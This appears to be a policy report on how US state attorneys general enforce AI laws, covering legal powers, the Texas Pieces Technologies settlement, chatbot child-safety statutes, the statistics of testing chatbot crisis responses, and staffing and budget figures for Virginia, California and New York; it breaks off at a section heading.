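# The capacity of US states to enforce their AI laws

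## Who enforces state AI laws and how a case proceeds

US states have passed many laws on artificial intelligence (AI), covering subjects from chatbots that talk to children to safety testing of the largest models. Most of these laws create no new agency and leave enforcement to the state attorney general (AG), whose office already had many other duties. What the laws achieve therefore depends in part on the office's enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, legal powers and information it can use to detect, prove and remedy violations. One view is that cases about everyday injuries use up the lawyers and technical experts that oversight of the most powerful AI models would need, while another is that an office needs those cases to learn how to do such oversight.

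### The attorney general's office

An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, who advises the state government, defends it in court and sues on the public's behalf. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, and the governor can dismiss the AG in only two, Alaska and Wyoming, according to former Maine AG James Tierney's *An Overview of the Office of State Attorney General* (2024). An AG can therefore usually act against a company without the governor's approval. Some of the authority to do so comes from statutes and state constitutions, but in most states it is rooted in common law, the body of custom and court precedent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Powers and Duties*.

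Suing companies is a fairly small part of an AG's work. Tierney describes the civil division, which advises state agencies and defends them in lawsuits, as the largest part of any AG's office. Other lawyers handle criminal matters and appeals. A separate branch, usually under a deputy for "public protection", handles consumer protection along with antitrust, the supervision of charities and, in about half the states, civil rights and labor. This branch does not represent an agency, so the AG has more freedom to choose cases there than anywhere else.

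Money is also a factor in that choice. Open Casebook reports that almost all public-protection divisions bring in more through settlements than they cost, especially in large multistate cases. Some AI cases end in better disclosures but no payment, so they don't help cover a division's costs.

A state attorney general's AI work usually goes to consumer-protection lawyers or to a privacy team among them. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Texas, New Hampshire and Virginia have set up such teams, after years in which tight state budgets left many attorneys general without dedicated privacy staff.

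Other bodies hold pieces of the work:

- California has a separate privacy agency, which enforces the state's privacy law alongside the AG. Its Office of Emergency Services receives safety-incident reports from developers of the most capable models, while the AG brings any lawsuit.
- New York has placed an oversight office for such developers inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services.
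- New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces a city rule on bias audits of hiring software.
- New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights works with the AG on algorithmic discrimination, as Crowell & Moring's *States are Taking Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes.

### The laws they enforce

AGs could use consumer-protection law against AI companies before any legislature wrote an AI law. Every state has a general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, modeled on the federal law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) lays out the federal tests. A practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable, and the claim is material. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers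 could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. State wording varies, though Texas, for example, tells its courts to take guidance from the federal interpretations.

These tests don't depend on the technology. An AG can treat a company's exaggerated claims about its software like claims about any other product. Massachusetts took this position in an advisory in April 2024, and Oregon and Connecticut have since issued similar guidance. But some states' statutes exempt whole industries. Gillis and colleagues report that twenty-one states exempt insurance companies, fourteen exempt utilities and seven exempt most lenders. Insurers and lenders are among the businesses most likely to use algorithms to make decisions about people.

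AGs can also use civil-rights, privacy and licensing laws, and sometimes criminal law. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives two examples from 2026: a Florida criminal investigation into a chatbot's part in a violent incident, and Pennsylvania's request for an injunction over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

Present-harm laws are AI statutes aimed at injuries that already occur, such as chatbot harm to minors, intimate deepfakes or biased decisions about jobs and loans. Frontier laws are aimed at catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. They require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety information, report incidents or, in some versions, submit to audits.

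Enforcement depends heavily on how a violation is discovered. The victim of a deepfake knows about it and can complain, but if a developer leaves a failed safety test out of its report, hardly anyone outside the company can tell.

### How a case proceeds

A 2024 Texas case shows most of the stages. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the model produces. The attorney general's office investigated under the Texas Deceptive Trade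 Practices Act, the state's general consumer-protection statute from 1973.

**Complaint or tip.** Most offices take complaints from the public. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101*, a staff member reads each one and decides whether to offer mediation between the consumer and the business, refer the matter to another agency, or do both. This work requires little technical knowledge, but someone must notice when many separate complaints describe the same fault. An office can also start from a company's public statements, such as the error rates Pieces had put on its website.

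**Preliminary inquiry.** A lawyer, often with an investigator, then checks whether the conduct could break a law that the office enforces and whether an exemption applies. The Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, for example, excludes causes of action that arise from a transaction worth more than $500,000, unless it concerns a consumer's home. If the customers are hospitals, the lawyer has to work out early whether that limit applies to a suit by the state.

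A state attorney general's office can use an **investigative subpoena** to order a company to hand over documents or testimony before any lawsuit begins. Many states, including Texas, call this a civil investigative demand. Under Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), the Texas consumer-protection division need only believe that someone may have documents relevant to a possible violation. If the company refuses, the division can ask a court to enforce the demand. The state's newer AI statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, directs the attorney general to open a complaint website. A single complaint is enough for a demand under the act, without reasonable suspicion or probable cause, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*.

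The usefulness of these demands depends on how well lawyers draft them. A request for "all documents about accuracy" may bring in a million emails. A lawyer can ask for the test set, the instructions to the human graders and the log of rejected test runs only by knowing that such things exist or by working with a technologist, a technical expert without a law license whom the office employs to help investigate companies.

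**Technical analysis.** Someone must then test whether the claim is true. Paxton's office called the Pieces figures "likely inaccurate" but did not describe its method, so the calculations here use only the advertised rate and assume that it is per summary. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, a tester would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none (at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none is 0.99999 to the power 300,000, or about 5%). Refuting the claim takes far fewer summaries. At the advertised rate, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing a severe hallucination, so finding two or three would be strong evidence against the claim.

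The state therefore needs only a modest sample, provided that people with medical training compare each summary with the patient's record and that everyone agrees what "severe" means. Pieces disputed that definition. In a statement printed by Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company said that its rates rested on an independently developed classification of errors by severity and that the industry has no common one. A statistician cannot settle that kind of dispute, which requires a clinician to judge which errors endanger a patient and a lawyer to argue what a hospital would reasonably have understood by the advertisement.

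**Notice and cure.** The Texas division must contact the company at least seven days before suing under the 1973 statute and tell it in general terms what it has allegedly done wrong. The division may skip this step if the company would probably destroy records or evade service, or if delay would cause irreparable injury. Stopping the conduct after the warning does not end the case.

A cure period is a set time in which a company can fix a violation to avoid a lawsuit. The Texas AI statute allows 60 days, according to BABL AI's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. By the time this period starts, the enforcing office has usually done the expensive part of its work. It must then judge whether the company has actually fixed the violation, which can take as much technical skill as finding it did. If the company has fixed it, the office collects no penalty.

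Many cases end in an agreement, and an attorney general can often settle without filing a complaint. Texas uses an assurance of voluntary compliance, which Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58* requires to be in writing and approved by a district court. The lawyers who negotiate these agreements still need technical advice, because a promise to be "accurate" is hard to enforce, unlike a promise to publish a formula, which is easy to check.

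The terms of the Pieces settlement tend to be checkable. According to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, if the company uses a metric to advertise accuracy, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and it must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses of its products. Pieces paid no penalty and admitted no violation. It complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said does not mention the safety of its products. Texas used a law half a century old to change how a company describes its AI, but no court tested the state's evidence.

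**Injunction and civil penalty.** If talks fail, trial lawyers and expert witnesses take over. The AG asks a court for an injunction, an order to stop the conduct, and usually for a civil penalty, a fine that goes to the state. The court may also order the company to compensate the people it harmed. In Texas, the penalty under the consumer statute is at most $10,000 per violation, with up to $250,000 more if the conduct aimed to take money or property from people aged 65 or over. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted one violation for each of four misled hospitals, the penalty would be at most $40,000, which is unlikely to worry a software company. If it counted every misleading advertisement, the total could be much higher. BABL AI puts the range under the AI statute at $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

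**Supervision of compliance.** An order or settlement does little if nobody checks compliance afterwards. Rangel expected the duties on Pieces to run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state. Law360 instead describes a duty, with no end date, to show compliance whenever the state demands it. Either way, the state needs a lawyer or technologist who remembers to ask and can tell whether a description of a metric is sound. Of all the stages, this one is closest to the continuous monitoring that a frontier developer's duties call for, as opposed to suing after a violation comes to light.

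### Who else may sue

A private right of action lets an injured person sue the company directly. Consumers have one under the general consumer-protection statutes of all fifty states, though Gillis and colleagues describe how lobbying has weakened it, in Mississippi almost to nothing. Texas has a fairly strong version. A person who relied on one of the deceptive practices listed in the statute and lost money as a result can recover that loss, or up to three times the amount if the company acted knowingly, plus lawyers' fees. The fees give private lawyers a reason to take cases that no individual could afford to bring.

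Under exclusive AG enforcement, which the Texas AI statute uses, only the state may sue for a violation. District and county attorneys can seek injunctions under the 1973 law after notifying the AG's office, but they have no such role under the AI statute. A single enforcer can apply an untried law consistently, and companies are spared suits brought mainly to extract a settlement, though Texas already makes consumers who bring groundless suits pay the other side's costs. The drawback is that the number of cases the AG can handle limits enforcement. If the office can handle five AI cases a year, a sixth violation will go unenforced under that statute, whereas a private firm might bring the sixth case if the statute had a private right of action.

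Private suits would relieve the state much less under frontier AI laws. A consumer in Texas has to show a loss to sue, and a developer that files a misleading safety report may not have caused any identifiable person a loss. Unless a legislature lets people sue without proof of injury, private lawyers will have no clients until harm has occurred, and the state will still have to find violations before then.

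## The present-harm laws and the work they create

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws that states had enacted that year by July 1. His center at New York University counted 159 in 2025, for a total of 268 in eighteen months. Other counts are lower. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, put the 2025 total at roughly 100, presumably because they define an AI law more narrowly.

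Only some of these laws give an AG anything to enforce. A law on how state agencies may use AI, for example, mostly produces requests for legal advice. Among the laws that bind companies, present-harm laws far outnumber frontier laws, which only the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed. Brennen found that companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with the user, were the most active subject of 2026, with 14 new laws by July. Eight came from states fully controlled by Republicans and six from states fully controlled by Democrats. States also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination fared badly, and Colorado cut back the best-known one.

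### Six states compared

California passed its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires operators to keep a protocol for suicidal statements and publish its details. When a user is a minor, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take breaks and block sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

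In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on chatbots and children. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits and yearly risk assessments of chatbots. SB 867 bans toys with companion chatbots for four years.

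New York's companion law is older and shorter. Its two main duties are to tell users that they are not talking to a person and to take "reasonable measures" when a user expresses suicidal thoughts (Cunningham, Witt and Acheson, 2026, *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). Connecticut's rules are broader. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* reports that companion chatbots there may not interact with minors unless they have safeguards against encouraging self-destructive behavior and give parents tools to manage the child's use. Employers must also tell workers and job applicants when they are interacting with AI.

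In the table, a dash marks a term that the summaries cited do not mention.

| State and law | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Cure period | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Keep and publish a protocol for suicidal statements; protect minors | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | — | January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | Yearly risk assessment, independent audit, crisis protocol, notices to parents | Public prosecutors; children and their parents | — | — | Signed September 10, 2026 |
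| California, SB 867 | No toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, for four years | — | — | — | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| New York, companion law | Notice that the user is not talking to a person; reasonable measures on suicidal statements | AG | Up to $15,000 a day | — | November 5, 2025 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions | AG only | Up to $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030 | January 1, 2027, but a court order blocks enforcement |
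| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Estimate users' age, protect minors, keep a suicide protocol, report yearly | AG | — | — | January 1, 2027 |
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) | No AI built or used with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | AG only | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation | 60 days | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No AI in employment decisions that has a discriminatory effect; notice to workers | Department of Human Rights; workers | Damages | — | January 1, 2026 |
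| Connecticut, 2026 provisions, including the CART Act | Safeguards for minors on companion chatbots; disclosure of AI to workers and applicants | — | — | — | First duties October 1, 2026 |

Some of these laws create little or no work for the AG. SB 243 relies on lawsuits by injured users, and Illinois sends complaints about hiring tools to its civil-rights agency. But TRAIGA and Colorado's SB 26-189 rely on the AG alone.

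### The status of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. Its start date was February 1, 2026, later changed to June 30. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the act would have required developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that deployed them to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers would also have had to write impact assessments and review their systems every year.

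In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act, and the US Department of Justice intervened in the case. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one that drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new act covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a business must give notice that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

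The replacement is due to start on January 1, 2027, but the AG cannot yet enforce it. The Colorado Department of Law, which the AG heads, adopted the detailed rules in late November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to ask the court for an injunction, and that the AG may not enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may decide not to file.

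The order, which the court entered on April 27 with both sides' agreement, also bars the AG from opening investigations under the act. The office therefore can't use the wait to send investigative subpoenas and prepare cases. As quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the order's bar applies to violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. Read literally, that would prevent the AG from pursuing conduct in early 2027 even after the order lapses.

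The act has already created work for the office. Its staff took public comments from June, published draft rules in August, revised them in October, held a hearing and adopted a final version in November, all before anyone could bring a case. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the office's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, and objects that such a promise does not bind the office later. Keeping the promise would reduce the number of cases, though each would probably take more work, since intent is hard to show without a company's internal messages.

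### What each duty takes to prove

A flat ban is the easiest duty to enforce. Under SB 867, an investigator can buy a toy, confirm that it contains a companion chatbot and check that the maker designed it for children under 16. The case doesn't depend on what the toy tells a child, although dangerous answers were part of the background to the ban. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) describes plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives.

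A missing disclosure is nearly as easy to prove if every user should have seen it. New York requires a notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, telling the user that they are not talking to a human. An investigator with an ordinary account can keep a conversation going for that long and take screenshots. To check whether an operator has published the protocol SB 243 requires, the investigator can visit the operator's website.

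Other disclosures go only to certain people, so an omission can go unnoticed. A rejected job applicant in Colorado who receives no notice may conclude that no automated tool was involved. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar duty in Connecticut, where employers must state in the notices they file before large layoffs whether AI played a part. A notice that wrongly leaves AI out looks the same as one from an employer that didn't use it. To find the violation, the state needs either the employer's records or a tip from an employee.

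State employees have to obtain and read risk assessments and audits. Under SB 1119 the audit reports stay confidential, and from 2028 the California AG must publish a yearly report on them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), which analyzed the April version of the bill, projected "significant" one-time costs for writing regulations and "major" annual costs for that report. The AG must produce the report every year even without suing anyone.

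Whoever reads these documents also has to recognize a weak one. Colorado's chatbot law requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A low number could mean that few users were at risk or that the system missed most of them, while a high number could mean that it detects risk well or that it flags harmless messages, such as song lyrics. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) asked the public which measures would be "misleading or unreliable indicators of effectiveness", so the office evidently saw the problem before the first report arrived.

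Finding discrimination or unsafe behavior usually requires a test or data analysis. For a hiring tool, the state can compare outcomes across groups in the employer's records, or submit matched applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's apparent sex. What the state must then prove depends on the statute. If a tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women with similar qualifications, Illinois could start building a case from that gap, because its law covers discriminatory effects. Texas would also need other evidence that the company intended to discriminate, because TRAIGA requires intent and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show it under the statute.

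Legislatures and AGs can reduce this burden by shifting part of the proof to the company. Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool had scored or ranked the person, the decision-maker had seen the result, and the outcome matched it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The company could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent human judgment. Without such a rule, the state would have to work out what a recruiter was thinking when she rejected someone with a low score.

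### Testing a chatbot's response to suicidal statements

Suppose New York's attorney general wants to know whether a companion chatbot complies with the state's law. An investigator writes 200 conversations in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts, runs each one once and counts a failure whenever the chatbot doesn't refer the user to a crisis service.

If the chatbot fails in 2% of such conversations, and the results are independent, an investigator who runs 200 of them has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of seeing at least one failure and should expect about four. At ten minutes each, the conversations take about 33 hours, which is short for work on a lawsuit. Longer conversations would take more time but may be more important to test, because OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards became "less reliable" as conversations grew longer, according to The Standard's *California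 enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

The test can't clear a company, because even if all 200 conversations end in a referral, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A single failure doesn't reveal much either, since a chatbot that fails only once in 1,000 conversations would still fail at least once in 200 about 18% of the time. Four failures are more informative, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

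Knowing the exact failure rate would not prove a violation. New York requires a protocol with reasonable measures to detect and address suicidal statements, and no detector catches every one. The company could argue that a stricter filter would do more harm than good. If a service has a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them contain a suicidal statement, a 2% failure rate means 20 missed users a day. A more sensitive filter might cut that to 10, but if it also reacted to 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, nearly 10,000 people a day would receive a hotline number they did not need. The company would say that users learn to ignore such messages. The state would answer that an unneeded phone number does little harm compared with missing a suicidal teenager. The state's argument seems better, but the 200 transcripts do not settle the question.

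The company could also challenge the scripts. An investigator who writes mostly oblique statements ("I won't need my things next month") will find more failures than one who writes direct ones, and neither set of scripts necessarily resembles what real users type. Operators often change their models, so a failure in March is weak evidence about the version a user talked to in January.

Comparing the chatbot with its competitors would strengthen the state's case. If the investigator runs the same scripts on rival products and they fail about 0.2% of the time, the company can hardly claim that 2% is the best anyone can do. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because a chatbot that fails 0.2% of the time would produce four or more failures in 200 conversations in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

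The company's own records would help even more. Cunningham and colleagues note that once an operator detects a suicidal statement, it must at least refer the user to a crisis service. If the user saw no referral, the system may have missed the statement, which leads to the argument about reasonableness, or it may have flagged the statement and still shown no referral, which breaches the fixed minimum. The user can't tell these apart, but the system's logs should show which happened. Internal messages could also show whether engineers knew about the failures and what a fix would have cost.

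So the scripted test mainly tells the office whether a subpoena is worth sending and what to ask for.

### Why ten laws do not make ten times the work

Much of the effort in a case goes into learning the product, which an office has to do only once. Suppose a first chatbot case takes 1,000 hours, of which 700 go to running tests, reading documents and understanding how the system works, and 300 to proving the elements of the statute. If the same company may have broken ten similar laws of the same state, the office needs about 700 + 10 × 300 = 3,700 hours rather than 10,000. The real proportions will vary, and the saving is larger when more of the work is shared.

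The chatbot laws overlap a good deal. Brennen found that most of the 2026 laws build on those California and New York passed in 2025, with the same basic warnings and the same attention to self-harm and to sexual content involving minors. The defendants overlap too, because the same widely used chatbots are available in every state. But overlap between states saves work only if the offices share their evidence. If ten AGs test the same chatbot separately, each will spend the 700 hours.

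Differences in wording reduce the saving. New York's law covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Colorado's covers any service open to the general public that primarily simulates human conversation. A general-purpose assistant probably falls under the Colorado definition, but a lawyer enforcing New York's law would first have to show that it has the listed features, which may take weeks of extra testing. States also differ on age checks, and stronger requirements are more common in bills that Republicans support. To prove a violation involving minors, an office must therefore check what its own state's law requires an operator to know about a user's age.

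Differences in cure periods also affect which evidence investigators look for. Colorado's attorney general may skip the 60-day cure period if a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, so the office has a reason to look for proof of knowledge early in the case.

Two laws in the same state can also define the same term differently. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum asked Colorado to align the definition of automated decision-making in its new act with the one in its privacy law, which already gives people rights over some of the same decisions. As long as the definitions differ, a lawyer handling a complaint about a loan refusal has to analyze the lender's software twice, once under each definition.

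## What enforcement capacity consists of and how much the states have

Enforcement capacity consists of staff, technical skill, money, legal powers and information. An office needs some of each, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose an attorney general's office with three experienced lawyers and a broad subpoena power investigates a hiring tool, and the company hands over the records of two million job applications. The lawyers can read the contract between the employer and the software's maker. But to find out whether the tool rejects women more often than similarly qualified men, someone has to clean the data, decide which applicants count as similarly qualified, and defend that decision under cross-examination. If the office has no one who can do this and no money to hire someone, the records are of little use to it.

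Hiring a technologist would remove that obstacle, but others may remain. The statute may have a 60-day cure period, which extra staff can't change, or the office may not know the tool exists. It learns of violations mainly from complaints, from reports that companies must file, and from employees. Asking for more information takes few resources. In September 2026 New York's attorney general published an alert urging workers to report "dangerous and potentially illegal activity" at companies that develop AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

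An office can also have money that it is not allowed to spend on a particular case. In California's Department of Justice, which the AG heads, the lawyers who handle gambling matters get most of their budget from two special funds. They cannot currently use either fund for lawsuits over illegal gambling (Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety, *Hearing Agenda*, 2026). An office's total budget and headcount are therefore poor guides to what it can do about AI.

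### Virginia

*Government Organizational Structure* (2025), a study by Virginia's legislative Joint Commission on Technology and Science, puts the state attorney general's full-time staff at about 585 and finds that two attorneys and two other employees work on consumer privacy. Those four enforce the state's consumer-data law, its genetic-privacy law and the federal law on children's online privacy.

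None of the office's 27 legal sections works only on enforcing technology law. Three attorneys and three other staff handle computer crimes, and six more attorneys advise state agencies on buying technology. With the privacy team, they total 16 people, just under 3% of the office. Few of them could easily switch to suing AI companies. The six attorneys who advise on buying technology, for example, have state agencies as clients. The office's stated priorities are violent crime, opioids and protecting older residents.

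The office told JCOTS about several obstacles that have little to do with staff. Courts often dismiss its suits against online platforms early under Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Large technology companies write terms of service that send disputes to courts in places like California. The state's consumer-data law gives companies a 30-day cure period to fix violations, and when a company uses it, the office has limited ability to tell the public what happened. A bigger budget would help the office argue over Section 230 and where disputes are heard, but only legislators can remove the cure period.

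JCOTS recommended a technology unit with 11 posts: five attorneys, two investigators, a paralegal, a legal secretary, a dispute-resolution specialist and a technologist. The 11 staff would cover cybersecurity, data privacy and algorithmic pricing as well as AI. JCOTS put the cost at $1,247,479 a year in salaries and benefits. The office supported the idea of expanding.

### California

In 2025 California's legislature considered SB 69, a bill that would have required the AG to build expertise in AI by designating a team, recruiting or training lawyers and technical staff, and working with universities and civil-rights groups. The AG would also have had to report to the legislature every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025), about a dozen other bills that session, on subjects from price-fixing algorithms to chatbots, would have given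 the AG and other public prosecutors more to enforce.

The department estimated that it would need 28 positions across its public-rights, criminal-law, general-counsel and operations divisions, as well as outside consultants to advise and train the new staff. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) gives the cost as $3.8 million in the first fiscal year and $7 million each year after that. The department said it could not implement the bill without a new appropriation.

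The California Senate passed SB 69 by 35 votes to 0, and two Assembly committees approved it unanimously. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, so the full Assembly did not vote on it that year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025). Cost is the most likely reason, since the policy committee had no opposition on file in July.

In February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office was already investigating xAI over sexualized images produced by its chatbot Grok. Reuters did not report the program's staff size or budget. That spring's budget requests assign AI posts to particular new laws, though the people in those posts may well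 work for the program too.

### Posts requested for new laws

A fiscal note estimates what a bill would cost the state, and is usually written while the bill is pending. In California, the governor can then request the money in the next budget. The table shows the 2026–27 requests related to AI or to similar consumer cases, from the Assembly agenda and Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

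| Law | Office | Posts | Cost in 2026–27 | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developers | AG | 8 | $2.2 million | General Fund |
| SB 53, frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund |
| AB 853, labels on AI-generated content | AG | 4 | $1.2 million | Consumer-penalty fund |
| AB 56, warning labels on social media | AG | 2 | $595,000 | Consumer-penalty fund |
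| SB 243, companion chatbots | AG | None | None | — |

These are requests. In March and April 2026 staff of both subcommittees recommended holding the items open, which postpones the decision.

SB 243 has no posts, presumably because it relies on lawsuits by injured users. The two AI-specific laws that the AG enforces account for 12 posts and $3.4 million, less than half of what the department had wanted for SB 69. The comparison is a little unfair to the state, because SB 69 was meant to build expertise for the whole department, while these posts serve two statutes. Still, 12 posts is about one in 500 of the department's proposed total of 6,093. That total was due to fall by 11, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

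The eight people requested for SB 53 would review complaints from whistleblowers, write a report to the legislature and bring any enforcement case. The department also expects to need $250,000 worth of outside consultants with "deep technical expertise". It has the power to enforce AB 853 but said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate AI disclosures or detect violations at the scale that law requires.

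Fiscal notes can also miss costs. According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5, the analysis available to legislators omitted the Office of Emergency Services' costs under SB 53, including the cost of a channel for confidential risk summaries, because late amendments changed the bill.

An AG who wants more staff for AI also has to compete with other parts of the same office. California's Department of Justice spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on disputes with the federal government in the year to June 2025. Those hours equal the work of about 51 people at 1,800 hours a year each. Eichelberger (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department asked for 16 new antitrust posts, rising to 34 the next year, to make up for weaker federal enforcement. The federal disputes and the antitrust request each involve more staff than the request for AI.

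In California, penalties under the general consumer statutes go into the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which the AG can spend on further consumer cases. This money should help pay for enforcement, but the state's General Fund borrowed $130 million of it in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5 shows the fund's projected balance falling from $216 million to $1.9 million in two years. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28 but has set no binding date. If repayment is late, the posts for AB 853 and AB 56 will depend on new penalties. The SB 53 posts are paid for from the General Fund, so they compete with schools and hospitals for money in every budget.

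### New York's AI unit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, 2026. Legal 500 describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team to work solely on AI. The unit belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The ASSET Unit is separate from the AI office in the state's financial regulator.

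The unit will lead the AG's enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, and of the state's rules on companion chatbots, including a ban from 2027 on features that are unsafe for children. According to the announcement, its remit also includes advertisements with AI-generated performers, intimate images shared without consent and the security of personal data. The unit will write policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

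By late November, James's office had begun looking for attorneys to staff the unit. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, about six weeks after the announcement. Hiring in a state office can easily take longer than that, so the unit may still be hiring when the first safety disclosures arrive. Accounts of the announcement give no staff number or budget and mention hiring only attorneys, so technical expertise may have to come from the existing technology bureau.

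A unit that an AG creates by announcement can start sooner than one created by statute, as California's experience with SB 69 suggests, but it is also easier to undo. Thirteen new AGs take office in January 2027, and an incoming AG can usually reassign a predecessor's staff unless the legislature has tied the posts to a particular law.

### The cost of a unit in every state

If all 50 states set up a unit like the one proposed in Virginia, at the same cost of $1,247,479 a year, the total would be about $62 million a year, or around 18 cents per US resident.

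The true cost would be higher, because Virginia's estimate of about $113,000 per post covers only salaries and benefits, not expert witnesses, software or office space. California's estimate for SB 69 was $250,000 per post, partly because it included consultants and probably because pay there is higher. Eleven posts at that rate would cost $2.75 million, and 50 units of that size would cost nearly $140 million. Most states would presumably fall between the two estimates.

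The cost per resident would also vary widely around this average. A unit would cost about 14 cents per resident in Virginia, which has nearly nine million people, and more than $2 in Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000. A small state can't solve this by scaling down its technical staff in proportion to its population, because a large company's chatbot is no simpler to investigate there than in a large state. Small states therefore have the most to gain from sharing staff.

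None of these sums is large for a state government. California spent about $20 million in one year on its disputes with the federal government. But each of the 50 legislatures would have to approve the money, and SB 69 failed to secure it even in a state that had gone further than most in regulating AI.

### How many cases a unit could carry

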